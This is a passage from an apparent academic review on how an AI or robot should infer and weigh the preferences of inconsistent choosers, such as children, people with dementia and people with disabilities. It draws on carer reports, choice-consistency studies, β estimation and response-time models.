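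Which carer the robot asks also matters. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020), a Japanese study, found that home care nurses' ratings agreed more closely with people's own reports than relatives' ratings did. *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*, a study of Irish adults with intellectual disabilities, reports a correlation of 0.80 between people's own scores and observers' scores, but only 0.69 for wellbeing. These correlations measure how well observers judge who has a better life, not how well they judge which dinner a person prefers. Observers' scores could still help a robot that follows Sen in giving some priority to whoever is worse off, because choices alone can't reveal who that is.

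None of these studies can test carers' accuracy where carers matter most, because researchers can check a carer only against someone who is able to answer. Ballard and Chapman point out that researchers have no such check for people with profound disabilities, so nobody can say which carer is more accurate.

### What a second source adds

Suppose a carer tells the robot how strongly Ben prefers y to x. We can write this as

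carer's report = Ben's true difference + carer's bias + random error

If the bias is 0 and the random error has variance v, the report adds information of 1/v. Unlike the information in Ben's choices, this doesn't depend on his β. With the same prior as before, the share of a person's true preference that reaches the robot's estimate becomes

share = (nβ²/4 + 1/v) / (1 + nβ²/4 + 1/v)

| Evidence | Share for Ben (β = 0.5) | Share for the grandparent (β = 0) |
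|---|---|---|
| Five choices | 0.24 | 0 |
| Five choices and a weak report (v = 8.8) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Five choices and a good report (v = 1) | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Five choices and three good, independent reports | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The weak report is as accurate as the carers in the 1996 study were about the items they had suggested, if we take the children's choices as the truth. Even a report this weak gives the grandparent some influence, which no number of choices could give.

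For Ben, the gain may not be worth the trouble. A carer who is right 71 percent of the time about which of two options he prefers is roughly as reliable as the majority of five of Ben's own answers. Asking Ben again may be simpler, although repetition has drawbacks too. Bigwood and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a person with dementia responded, "Why are you asking me again?"

If the carer is biased, 43 percent of the bias passes into the robot's estimate for Ben when the robot has a good report and five choices. If the carer leans towards x by 2, the robot will on average estimate that Ben prefers x by 0.30, although he actually prefers y by 1. After 320 of Ben's choices, only about 5 percent of the bias remains. The grandparent needs a carer's report most, but 50 percent of the bias stays in the robot's estimate for the grandparent however many choices it records.

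Asking the same carer again reduces the random error but not the bias. A nurse and a relative are more likely to have different biases than two relatives who have discussed the matter. Carers may also mean different things by a "strong" preference, which brings back the problem of scale that the third view is meant to solve.

### Speaking for someone else

The most serious objection to using carers' reports is that the person's own views may be ignored. The review *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* found that people's own reports and their carers' reports differed most on independence, and that some younger adults felt their carers were holding them back. A robot that asked only the carers would miss that complaint.

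Suppose Ana looks after Ben and unintentionally reports her own dinner preference as his. If the robot treats her report as reliable, its average estimate after five answers changes from Ben preferring y by 0.24 to Ben preferring x by 0.30. Ana's influence rises from four times Ben's to about ten times. Carers' state of mind can also matter. *Depression of Family Caregivers Is Associated with Disagreements on Life-Sustaining Preferences* links depression in carers to differences between what they and patients with dementia want.

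Defenders can reply that treating a carer's report as evidence of the person's wishes doesn't hand the decision to the carer. The robot should keep asking the person, give less weight to reports from people with a stake in the result, and let the person object. Designers also shouldn't assume that someone who needs a carer to answer today will always need one. *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion* (Block and Roberts, 2025) studied US nursing home residents whose preferences staff had recorded twice in 2019. The type of respondent changed between the two recordings for 40,799 residents, and about a third of them went from having a relative or staff member answer to answering for themselves.

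Better questions can make a carer's report unnecessary. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* describes a simplified sign-language interview for 61 deaf people with intellectual disabilities. The interview worked for 44, all with mild or moderate disabilities, and their answers were reasonably stable over six months. They rated their quality of life higher than their carers did.

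### Wishes and wellbeing

Using measures of emotion and quality of life could also lead a robot to override what a person asks for. If it finds that the grandparent is calmer after soup, it might serve soup every evening despite repeated requests for curry. The Committee insists that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes, so it would object to overruling a clear wish for the sake of wellbeing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more open to this, because they think a person's values can take priority over an immediate request.

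The two positions are compatible in many cases. If the grandparent asks for curry but always pushes it away, the reaction is evidence that the request didn't express what they wanted, or that they have forgotten what curry tastes like. The robot can offer a spoonful of each dish and ask again. The positions conflict when the grandparent understands the choice and still wants the curry that causes heartburn. For an adult, the Committee's answer seems right to us in a matter as small as dinner, since being overruled every evening is worse than minor discomfort. The case is harder when the stakes are higher, and a robot that can't tell whether the person understands the choice has no neutral way to resolve it.

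### Simpler questions can change the answer

Support can also change the preference it is meant to reveal. Offering two dishes instead of ten leaves out eight that the person might have liked better, and whoever picks the two has considerable power. The Committee warns of undue influence, which it identifies by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. But a helper can steer someone without any of these, by the order in which they mention the options.

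No wording is completely neutral, however, and the standard question is no safer than the alternatives. It led one woman to ignore a book she later read and another to choose pens she didn't use. Designers can vary the wording, order and pairs, and put more trust in a preference that stays the same. They can also check whether the person later eats, reads or uses what they chose.

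## Are children, very old people and people with cognitive disabilities less consistent choosers?

The evidence only partly supports the household example's assumption that toddlers and people with dementia choose less reliably than other people. Seven-year-olds contradict themselves more often than older children, though mostly in small ways. Older adults do worse than younger ones on some complicated tasks and about as well on some simple ones. People with mild or moderate dementia often give the same answer when asked twice. Researchers know least about toddlers and people with advanced dementia, whose choices are probably the hardest to interpret.

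### Two measures of consistency

Economists look for contradictions in a person's choices. Suppose a child takes 3 boxes of juice and 2 bags of chips from a list that also offers 2 boxes and 4 bags. From a second list, the child takes 2 boxes and 3 bags, although 4 boxes and 2 bags are on offer. If more is always better, the first choice implies that 3 boxes and 2 bags are better than 2 boxes and 3 bags, and the second implies the opposite, so no utilities fit both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions.

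A count of contradictions treats trivial and serious ones alike, so economists also calculate an efficiency index, which equals 1 if there are no contradictions. An index of 0.95 means that some set of utilities fits all the choices if we let the person waste up to 5 percent of the budget each time. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that this allowance may correspond to a just noticeable difference.

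People can score perfectly on a consistency test without choosing what they want. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry first planned to compare children with graduate students and faculty in economics. But the economists recognized the test and said afterwards that they had mainly tried to avoid embarrassing contradictions. Most took as much as possible of one snack, which they knew would guarantee a perfect score.

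Psychologists more often estimate β from learning tasks. In a typical task, a person repeatedly chooses between two pictures, one of which pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Researchers model what the person expects from each picture after every result, then use the Boltzmann formula to predict the next choice. They call β the "inverse temperature". Its size depends on the units of the reward, so we can compare β between age groups within one task, but not with Ana's 4 or Ben's 0.5.

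### Children

Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21). Each person picked a favourite combination of juice and chips from each of 11 lists, had two chances to change their mind, and got to keep one of their picks. For comparison, the researchers simulated random choosers who picked each combination as often as the real participants had.

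| Group | Choices that contradicted another choice, out of 11 | Efficiency index | People with no contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random choosers | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The second graders contradicted themselves about twice as often as the undergraduates, but their efficiency index was almost the same. Their mistakes were more frequent but small, as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts. The 11-year-olds hardly differed from the undergraduates, although Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might reveal a difference.

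Part of the children's inconsistency came from hasty first answers. Second graders changed an average of 2.0 choices when given the chance, compared with 0.75 for undergraduates. The second graders who changed more choices ended up with fewer contradictions than expected from their first answers. Among 37 sixth graders, those with better math scores had somewhat fewer contradictions, but the difference could have been due to chance.

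A child may also be inconsistent because their preferences are still forming. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between toys, between lotteries, and between ways of sharing with someone else. Consistency was related to how well the children knew their own preferences. This knowledge developed at different rates for the three kinds of choice, so a child who is unsure about lotteries may be quite sure about toys. General reasoning skills and attention could not fully account for the pattern.

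In learning tasks, β usually rises with age. *Expecting the unexpected* (Topel, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of learning that included adolescents. Of the 15 studies in its tables that compared β between age groups, 11 found higher values in older participants and four found no difference. The youngest participants in these 15 studies were 6 years old.

A higher β doesn't always mean better decisions. In one experiment that Topel and colleagues describe, 291 people aged 8 to 30 looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the winning box switched without warning. β rose steadily with age, but 13-to-15-year-olds found the coin most often.

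A low β doesn't have to mean error, either. *Developmental Changes in Learning* explains that people may choose the option that seems worse because they want to find out more about it. A toddler who refuses the pasta she loved on Monday might be curious about the fish. The experiment in *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* largely removed this motive by also showing participants what the other option would have paid. Choices still became less random between adolescence and early adulthood, so curiosity is unlikely to explain the whole change at those ages.

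*Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* reports a study of 298 children aged 3 to 17 and 87 adults, who played a video game in which they had to discover which movements earned rewards. Children aged 3 to 8 failed to learn when the target could be anywhere along a continuous range and rewards depended partly on chance. They did much better when the game had separate targets and reliable rewards. Younger children also had more "motor noise", which in this study includes errors of perception and memory as well as imprecise movement. A young child who points at one option may therefore have meant to choose another.

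The same children can look incapable in one version of a game and competent in another, so it's hard to attribute a low score to the child alone. Two-year-olds are too young for most of these tasks, so any estimate of a toddler's β is an extrapolation from older children. β rises during childhood, which makes a low value for toddlers plausible, but designers can't tell from that rise how low it should be.

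### Older adults in the Netherlands

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence on age. The study was an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. The average efficiency index was 0.881.

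Dan Silverman, a member of the team, presented the results by age in a later talk, *Decisionmaking Quality* (2015). People aged 50 to 64 scored 5.2 percentage points lower than people under 35 with similar income, education and other characteristics, and people aged 65 and over scored 5.1 points lower. The gap for people aged 35 to 49 was 1.6 points, which could have been chance.

The whole drop appeared before 65. If the illnesses of old age were the main cause, we would expect the oldest group to do worse than people in their fifties. However, older people who join an online panel are probably healthier than others their age, and generations may differ in schooling and comfort with a computer mouse. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and because it groups everyone over 65 together, we can learn little from it about 90-year-olds.

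The gap is also small compared with the differences within each age group, at about a third of the scores' 14-point standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person under 35 would score higher than a randomly chosen person over 65 only about 60 percent of the time. People with a partner scored 2.6 points lower than people without one, which is half the age gap. The β formula fitted to PRISM likewise assigned higher reliability to people who had never married. A designer who wouldn't give someone's wishes less weight because they are married should hesitate to do so because of their age.

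Simple habits may hide part of the difference. Choi and colleagues found that 29 people almost always put all their points in the same account, even when it was the more expensive one, which produces a perfect index. A stricter version of the test checks whether choices would stay consistent if the two accounts swapped places, which should make no difference because each was equally likely to pay. On this version, the gap was 7.7 points for people aged 50 to 64 and 8.1 for those 65 and over.

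### Simple and complicated choices in old age

Older adults' difficulties may depend on how much they have to keep in mind. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults*, compared the two age groups on choices involving two goods and choices involving three. With two goods, older adults contradicted themselves about as often and as seriously as younger adults. With three, they did so more often and more seriously than younger adults. Working memory and IQ scores were related to consistency only in the three-good choices.

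An earlier version of the paper, *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, adds that older adults relied more on simple rules, which helped them stay consistent when choices involved two goods. That consistency should help a robot learn from choices between soup and pasta, but the rule may have nothing to do with the food. If someone always takes the first dish mentioned, the robot would learn that they prefer whichever dish is mentioned first.

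Other evidence doesn't fit this account. In *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults*, Badham and Hamilton asked people about their political, nutritional and medical preferences and then had them choose between politicians, foods and medicines. Age differences were much the same whether people had a little information or a lot. Some choices based on simpler information matched people's stated preferences less well. Removing details makes a choice easier to follow, but it can also remove the detail a person cares about, so designers can't assume that simplifying a choice always closes the gap.

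Two of the learning studies reviewed by Topel and colleagues included people over 60. In both, older adults performed worse than young adults, though neither study estimated β. In one, people had to predict an outcome that sometimes changed abruptly, and the older adults adjusted their predictions less after new results. This would cause trouble in a household where the menu kept changing, but it wouldn't necessarily make someone choose erratically among dinners they have eaten for decades.

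### Quality-of-life choices by people over 65

*Using discrete choice experiments to understand preferences for quality of life* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2010) analysed choices by people aged 65 and over in the UK. The choices were meant to provide a standard set of values for measuring older people's quality of life. Between 6 and 10 percent of respondents belonged to a group that often misunderstood the task.

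The other respondents fell into two groups. The first, mostly women living alone, particularly disliked losing their independence. The second, which included men living alone and older people living with a spouse, cared more about avoiding isolation. A standard model with one β for everyone couldn't separate these differences in taste from differences in randomness.

Flynn and colleagues also found that choices were less random (a higher β) among people who had any educational qualification and among people with a higher quality of life. If designers fitted a pooled model to such data, people with the lowest quality of life would tend to have the least influence on the model's estimate of what makes a good life.

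The finding doesn't show why their choices were more random. Poor health or distress could make it harder to concentrate on a survey, and people with little schooling may have less practice with abstract comparisons. Some people may also have had trouble judging which option they valued more. A clearer question might have helped at least the group that misunderstood the task.

### Repeated answers in nursing homes and dementia

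Asking the same question twice tests consistency more directly and requires no calculations or learning. For *Preference Consistency* (2020), researchers asked nursing home residents about their everyday preferences twice, 5 to 7 days apart. Residents of ordinary nursing homes gave exactly the same answer 66 percent of the time, and residents of homes for US military veterans did so 56 percent of the time. By a looser standard of agreement, the figures were 95 and 88 percent.

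Most of the changes were therefore small. The study had no comparison group of younger adults, so the figures can't show that the residents were less consistent than anyone else. The gap between the two kinds of home is twice the age gap in the Dutch experiment, although the scales are different. The gap between the homes may reflect differences in health, the mix of men and women, or how the interviews went.

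People with mild to moderate dementia can also give stable answers about daily life a week apart. Mohr, Rädke and colleagues, in *Acceptability, Reliability, and Inconsistency in an Analytic Hierarchy Process-Survey*, asked 50 people with dementia and 25 physicians to compare aspects of care in pairs. When the researchers repeated questions, 3 of the 50 patients (6 percent) and 2 of the 25 physicians (8 percent) changed their minds about which aspect was more important. On this evidence, the patients were much more like Ana than like Ben, who would contradict himself nearly half the time. However, some patients may have remembered their first answer, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between patients and physicians.

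The survey also asked how much more important one aspect was than the other. Someone who says that comfort is twice as important as speed, and speed three times as important as cost, should say that comfort is six times as important as cost. Researchers measure departures from this with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and about 1 for random ones. The average was 0.261 for patients and 0.181 for physicians. Mohr and colleagues considered both acceptable, but they set the limit at 0.3 for patients and 0.2 for physicians.

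The patients were consistent about which aspect they preferred but somewhat less consistent about how much they preferred it. The rating scale may be partly responsible, since people who used large numbers more often had higher ratios. There was no significant link between a person's ratio and their clinical characteristics. A robot that counts votes might therefore serve people with dementia well, but one that adds up the sizes of preferences would have worse data.

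### When the question is too hard

Performance fell quickly when people with dementia had to weigh several features at once. In *Dyadic Discrete Choice Experiments Enable Persons with Dementia and Informal Caregivers*, Dutch researchers asked 15 people with dementia (average age 76) to choose between two packages of home care. The packages first differed in two features, such as help with washing and social activities. The interviewer added features until the person could no longer cope or reached the maximum of six. Family carers did the same task, starting with four features, and 14 pairs then did it together.

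| Most features handled in one choice | People with dementia | Carers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not complete the first choice | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

People who scored higher on a cognitive screening test could handle more features, about one more for every four points. This is good evidence that a person's condition affects how much they can compare, but it doesn't show how often they pick the option they like less.

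The interviews also showed how erratic answers can arise. Only 2 of the 15 people understood the task immediately after the practice round. During the interview, some forgot what a feature meant or came to understand it differently, so the same words meant different things to them in successive choices. Others ignored a feature they hadn't understood, or counted the attractive features in each package and chose the one with more. A few picked a package without giving any reason.

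Some difficulties weren't specific to dementia. Patients and their carers both found it hard to imagine what help they might need in the future, and both tended to favour the care they already had. An actual choice between soup and pasta avoids these problems, so if the robot estimated the grandparent's β from questions about hypothetical care packages, the estimate would probably be too low for the dinner choice.

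Working with a carer allowed about a fifth of the people with dementia to handle more features. But they were also likely to follow the carer's opinion once they had heard it, so their answers could become more consistent because they had adopted the carer's preference. A robot that measured only consistency would treat this as an improvement.

All these studies leave out people who can't be interviewed. The results for mild and moderate dementia give some reason to doubt that a diagnosis makes someone a random chooser, but they don't extend to the late stages. A β of 0 for the grandparent is a useful extreme case in a calculation, but designers have no good data to show whether it fits a real person with advanced dementia.

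### Intellectual disability, mental illness and autism

There is even less evidence about people with intellectual disabilities. The deaf adults who gave stable answers in the sign-language interview all had mild or moderate disabilities, and researchers didn't compare them with people without disabilities. Paired preference assessments could provide some of the missing evidence. With 16 items there are 560 sets of three, and in each set the choices may be circular, such as juice over music, music over a hug and a hug over juice. A random chooser would produce about 140 circular sets, give or take 10, so an hour of choices is enough to tell most people apart from a random chooser. Researchers don't seem to have compared these counts between people with and without disabilities.

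People with mental illness may look like inconsistent choosers partly because researchers record their choices incorrectly. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Raymond Battalio and others with women in a psychiatric hospital, who bought goods at a shop where the researchers changed the prices. Between 5 and 50 percent of the women contradicted themselves, depending on how the analysis allowed for mistakes in recording the purchases. In a 1997 experiment by Reinhard Sippel, 24 of 42 college students contradicted themselves, but the tests were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the patients were more consistent. Recording mistakes could account for up to nine tenths of the patients' apparent inconsistency. A household robot that mishears a request or confuses two dishes would also make a person's choices look less consistent than they are.

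Autistic people's choices show that a cognitive disability or difference doesn't always make people less consistent. In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017) asked adults to choose between consumer products in the presence of a third, less attractive one. The third product shouldn't affect which of the other two a person prefers, but it often does. It influenced autistic participants less than other participants. A similar effect was also weaker in older adults than in college students when they chose among supermarket discount cards.

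These results don't show that autistic people have a higher β in general, because someone can ignore an irrelevant third option and still make random mistakes. If they did have a higher β, a pooled model would give them more influence than other people who care just as much, which would be as hard to justify as giving Ben less.

### Who fails consistency tests in surveys

Surveys often check whether people are paying attention, for example by repeating a question or offering a choice in which one option is better in every way. *Who pays attention in stated‐choice surveys?* (Özdemir, Mohamed and colleagues, 2010) compared the people who passed and failed such tests in eight surveys. White women with higher incomes and more education were less likely to fail. Most earlier studies of inconsistency had dropped the people who failed, without reporting who they were. Dropping them would leave a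 whiter, richer and better educated sample than the one the researchers had recruited.

The result for income and education agrees with the Dutch experiment, in which people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes, and people with little education scored 2.6 points lower than people with a lot. The result for women differs from that experiment, in which women scored 2.4 points lower than men. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among people who rated the harmfulness of prompts. A group's relative consistency thus seems to depend on the task. Education could matter because it improves people's decisions, or because educated people have more practice with survey-style questions.

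### One person can have several levels of consistency

If consistency is a stable trait, a person who does well on one test should do well on others. There is some support for this. Choi and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the efficiency index had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even among those with similar incomes and education. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.

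Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the same people in two settings. They took 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought meat and vegetables every month for two years, and had them make 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch experiment. The customers' consistency in the experiment did not correlate with their consistency in the supermarket. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

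A second experiment with 302 customers suggests that the setting matters more than the subject of the choice. In the experimental setting, people who were consistent about risk were moderately likely to be consistent about sharing money and about food as well. In the supermarket, the correlations between different kinds of food and between different years were mostly low. People's purchases there were also more random than their choices in the experiments, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. (A membership card may also record shopping for a whole family, whose members want different things.)

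Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be a set of skills. If so, a single β for each person is the wrong quantity to estimate, and inferring β from someone's age or diagnosis is worse. To estimate how reliably the grandparent chooses dinner, a robot would have to use the grandparent's own dinner choices.

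## Can error be told apart from weak, changing or context-dependent preference?

Ben picks y 62 percent of the time. If the rest of his choices are mistakes, a robot that gives him an eighth of Ana's influence undercounts his stake by a factor of eight. If he chooses as reliably as Ana but cares an eighth as much, as the second view supposes, the same robot gives him the right influence. He may also have changed his mind, or want different things in different circumstances. The number of times he chose x and y fits all of these explanations, so designers need a further assumption to choose between them.

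### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is because we can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help us infer what they want, since the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person does.

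Ben's choices could also have stranger explanations. He might want neither dinner and pick y 62 percent of the time out of habit. Or he might prefer x by 1 but tend to pick whatever he likes less, which corresponds to a β of −0.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that error can't be told apart from preference by the common scientific practice of choosing the simplest explanation among those that fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner (how a person chooses) and the reward function (what the person wants). Some of the shortest programs describe a person who wants exactly what they do, a person who wants nothing, and a person who wants the opposite of what they do and always fails to get it. A realistic description needs a longer program because it has to include the person's biases. Someone could design a programming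 language in which the realistic description is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann think their argument holds for any reasonable language.

They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation. They don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally and so must already share some of these assumptions.

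The Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the habit and the reversed preference but leaves frequent error indistinguishable from weak preference. Armstrong and Mindermann set this kind of ambiguity aside because it doesn't change which option is best for the person, although it affects Ben's influence on a shared decision.

### Measuring β on an assigned goal

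If designers know what a person is trying to achieve, they can count the person's mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this with seven people, who were each given five goals in a simple navigation game. For each goal, they compared five pairs of routes and steered five routes themselves, using deliberately slippery controls. The researchers estimated β from four of the goals and used it to infer the fifth. When people steered, this worked better than assuming a β of 1. It made little difference for the comparisons, where people made hardly any mistakes.

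The paper also explains why overestimating β does the most harm. If a person never errs, their true preferences fit the data as well as any others, whatever β the system assumes. But if the person does err, the probability of that mistake under their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the system treats the mistake as strong evidence for the wrong preference.

Suppose the robot knows that Ben prefers either x or y by 1, but not which, and he answers five times. If it assumes a β of 4, even a three-to-two split makes it 98 percent sure of the majority answer, though the majority answer is wrong 28 percent of the time. If it assumes a β of 0.5 for Ana and she picks x five times, it correctly concludes that she prefers x, but it is only 92 percent sure, which is less confident than it should be. The paper therefore advises designers who are unsure about β to guess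 low.

This is good advice for a robot that serves one person, but it can cause problems when the robot adds up several people's utilities. After a very long record, the estimated preference equals the true preference times the true β, divided by the assumed β. If the robot assumes a β of 4 for Ben, it estimates his preference at 0.125. If it guesses low, at 0.25, the estimate is 2, which gives him more influence relative to Ana.

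Measuring β this way works only if people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own. The researchers acknowledge assuming they can "incept" a goal into someone's head. A person with dementia might forget the assigned goal but still know which soup they like.

If the game awards points, the test measures how reliably Ben responds to a difference of one point. Designers can't apply that result to dinner without knowing how many points his preferred dinner is worth to him, which is what they were trying to find out. Ben will also look more erratic than he is if he doesn't care about the game.

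Even with the right units, the test needs many answers. With 20 two-option questions and a utility difference of 1, the standard error of Ben's estimated β would be 0.46, almost as large as β itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 430 questions, or about 60 if the utility difference were 5.

### Comparing people with one another

*Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper, proposes estimating several people's β values and the utilities of the options together, without a calibration test. If the log odds of Ana's choices are eight times those of Ben's on every question, the method estimates that her β is eight times his. It can recover only such ratios, and only if people share the same utilities, so their preferences must match in strength as well as direction. If Ben wanted the same things as Ana but cared an eighth as much about all of them, the method would produce the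 same ratio and mistake his weaker preferences for lower rationality.

A low β also means different things in different papers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) rates annotators on a scale from 1 (perfect) through 0 (a "spammer" who answers at random) to −1 ("adversarial"). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats the corresponding parameter as a measure of the annotator's commitment to the work. On the first scale, Ben's honest disagreement with Ana could make him look adversarial.

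Choice modellers have more experience with this problem, which they call scale heterogeneity. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four features. The first group cared about all four features. The second cared about only two and chose more randomly. A model that gave both groups the same preferences and let only their consistency differ fitted so well that the standard test did not reject it. In this model's estimates, the second group cared about all four features but was about a third as consistent as the first, so a real lack of interest in two features looked like error.

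To fit such a model, researchers must set one group's scale to 1, and the choice of group is arbitrary. Davis and colleagues show how much it can matter with a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organizations, who picked the most and least important of several reasons for not monitoring protected fishing areas. The model divided them into a consistent quarter and an erratic three quarters. The researchers then presented the same model in four ways:

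| Choices with the scale set to 1 | Reasons that differ clearly from the reference reason |
|---|---|
| Most important reason, consistent quarter | 3 of 6 |
| Least important reason, consistent quarter | 1 of 6 |
| Most important reason, erratic three quarters | 1 of 6 |
| Least important reason, erratic three quarters | 0 of 6 |

All four versions fit the data equally well. A researcher who published only the first would suggest that fishers in general distinguished between several reasons, although the data show this for only a quarter of them. Davis and colleagues find that the problem arises when the scale difference is estimated imprecisely, and they recommend reporting the results for every group. This shows readers that the choice between versions is arbitrary, but not whether the erratic group cares less or makes more mistakes.

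### How long people take to decide

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so several researchers have proposed using response times as a second source of evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, a, in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility difference, d, but also fluctuates randomly. This gives

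probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a. A cautious person waits for more evidence, and is therefore slower and more consistent. Choices alone reveal only the product a × d. If we count each choice of one option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is d/a. Multiplying this by a × d gives d², so the robot can work out both how cautious people are (a) and how much they care (d).

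In the table, the robot uses these formulas on very long records. Time is in the model's own units.

| Person | Picks preferred option | Average decision time | Robot's estimate of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98.2% | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Ben, if he cares as much as Ana but hurries | 62.2% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Ben, if he is as cautious as Ana but cares an eighth as much | 62.2% | 3.92 | 0.125 |
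| Ben, if he is as cautious and cares as much, but his evidence fluctuates 2.8 times as much | 62.2% | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Response times clearly separate haste from weak preference, since Ben would take 64 times as long to decide with a weak preference as he would in haste. The last row is harder to identify because the formulas assume that everyone's evidence fluctuates equally. That may be false if Ben struggles to remember what each dish tastes like, and the robot would then give him about a third of the influence he should have. We can't detect this from choices or response times, because multiplying a person's preference, threshold and fluctuations by the same number leaves both exactly the same.

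The robot must also subtract the time a person needs to take in the question and to point or speak. In the 2024 paper's simulations, which were based on three real datasets, response times helped identify a person's favourite option, and not knowing this extra time made almost no difference. Subtracting it matters more when the robot compares people. If Ben hurries but takes an extra 0.5 units of time to raise his hand, the robot will estimate his preference at 0.33 instead of 1 unless it subtracts that time.

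*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and learns only from the order, to avoid comparing fast people with slow ones. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched the standard model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. A robot could use it to learn that Ben cares more about his bedtime than about his dinner, but not whether he cares as much as Ana does, because the method ignores differences in speed between people.

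*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that researchers can use response times to infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution of random error, provided that the response times meet a certain condition. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining. It proves that the model can stay wrong however many choices it gets, and that adding response times fixes this. The proof of failure covers a simple one-layer model, so it doesn't show that every system that learns only from choices would have the same bias.

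### Prices, waiting times and fixed labels

Measuring preference in money can remove β from the comparison. Suppose Ben's preferred dinner costs m dollars more than the alternative, and each dollar is worth λ to him in utility. He then chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(d − λm))), which is one half when m = d/λ, whatever his β is. The robot can vary the price until he chooses each dinner equally often, although it will need more answers from Ben than from Ana.

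How much people will pay depends partly on how much a dollar matters to them. If Ana and Ben care equally about dinner, but a dollar is worth 0.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben, who is poorer, she will pay 2 dollars for her preferred dinner and he will pay 1. A robot that measures preferences in dollars would therefore give her twice his influence. A toddler also doesn't understand prices, and someone with dementia may no longer handle their own money. Measuring preferences by waiting time has a similar bias, because waiting a few minutes may be much harder for a toddler than for a retired person with a free evening.

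*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses fixed labels called "anchors". Each anchor is the probability that an option's value exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper proves that two anchors can separate the size of rewards from the size of random error. In the paper, random error varies between a language model's responses, but the same calculation works for people.

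Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "excellent" means at least 2. Over many evenings, Ana calls the fish acceptable 97.7 percent of the time and excellent 2.3 percent of the time. Ben's figures are 69 and 31 percent. If their errors follow a bell curve, both value the fish at 1, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben. This inference holds only if the labels mean the same thing to both people. If the gap between "acceptable" and "excellent" is half as large for Ben, the robot will estimate his preferences to be twice as strong as they are.

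### Changed minds and changed circumstances

The order of Ben's choices can help distinguish a change of mind from random error when the totals can't. If he picks x on the first 38 evenings and y on the next 62, he has almost certainly changed his mind. If the choices are mixed together, random error is more plausible, though his preference might also vary with his mood from day to day.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for such changes in moral preferences. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. In each session, they answered 60 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time.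 The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

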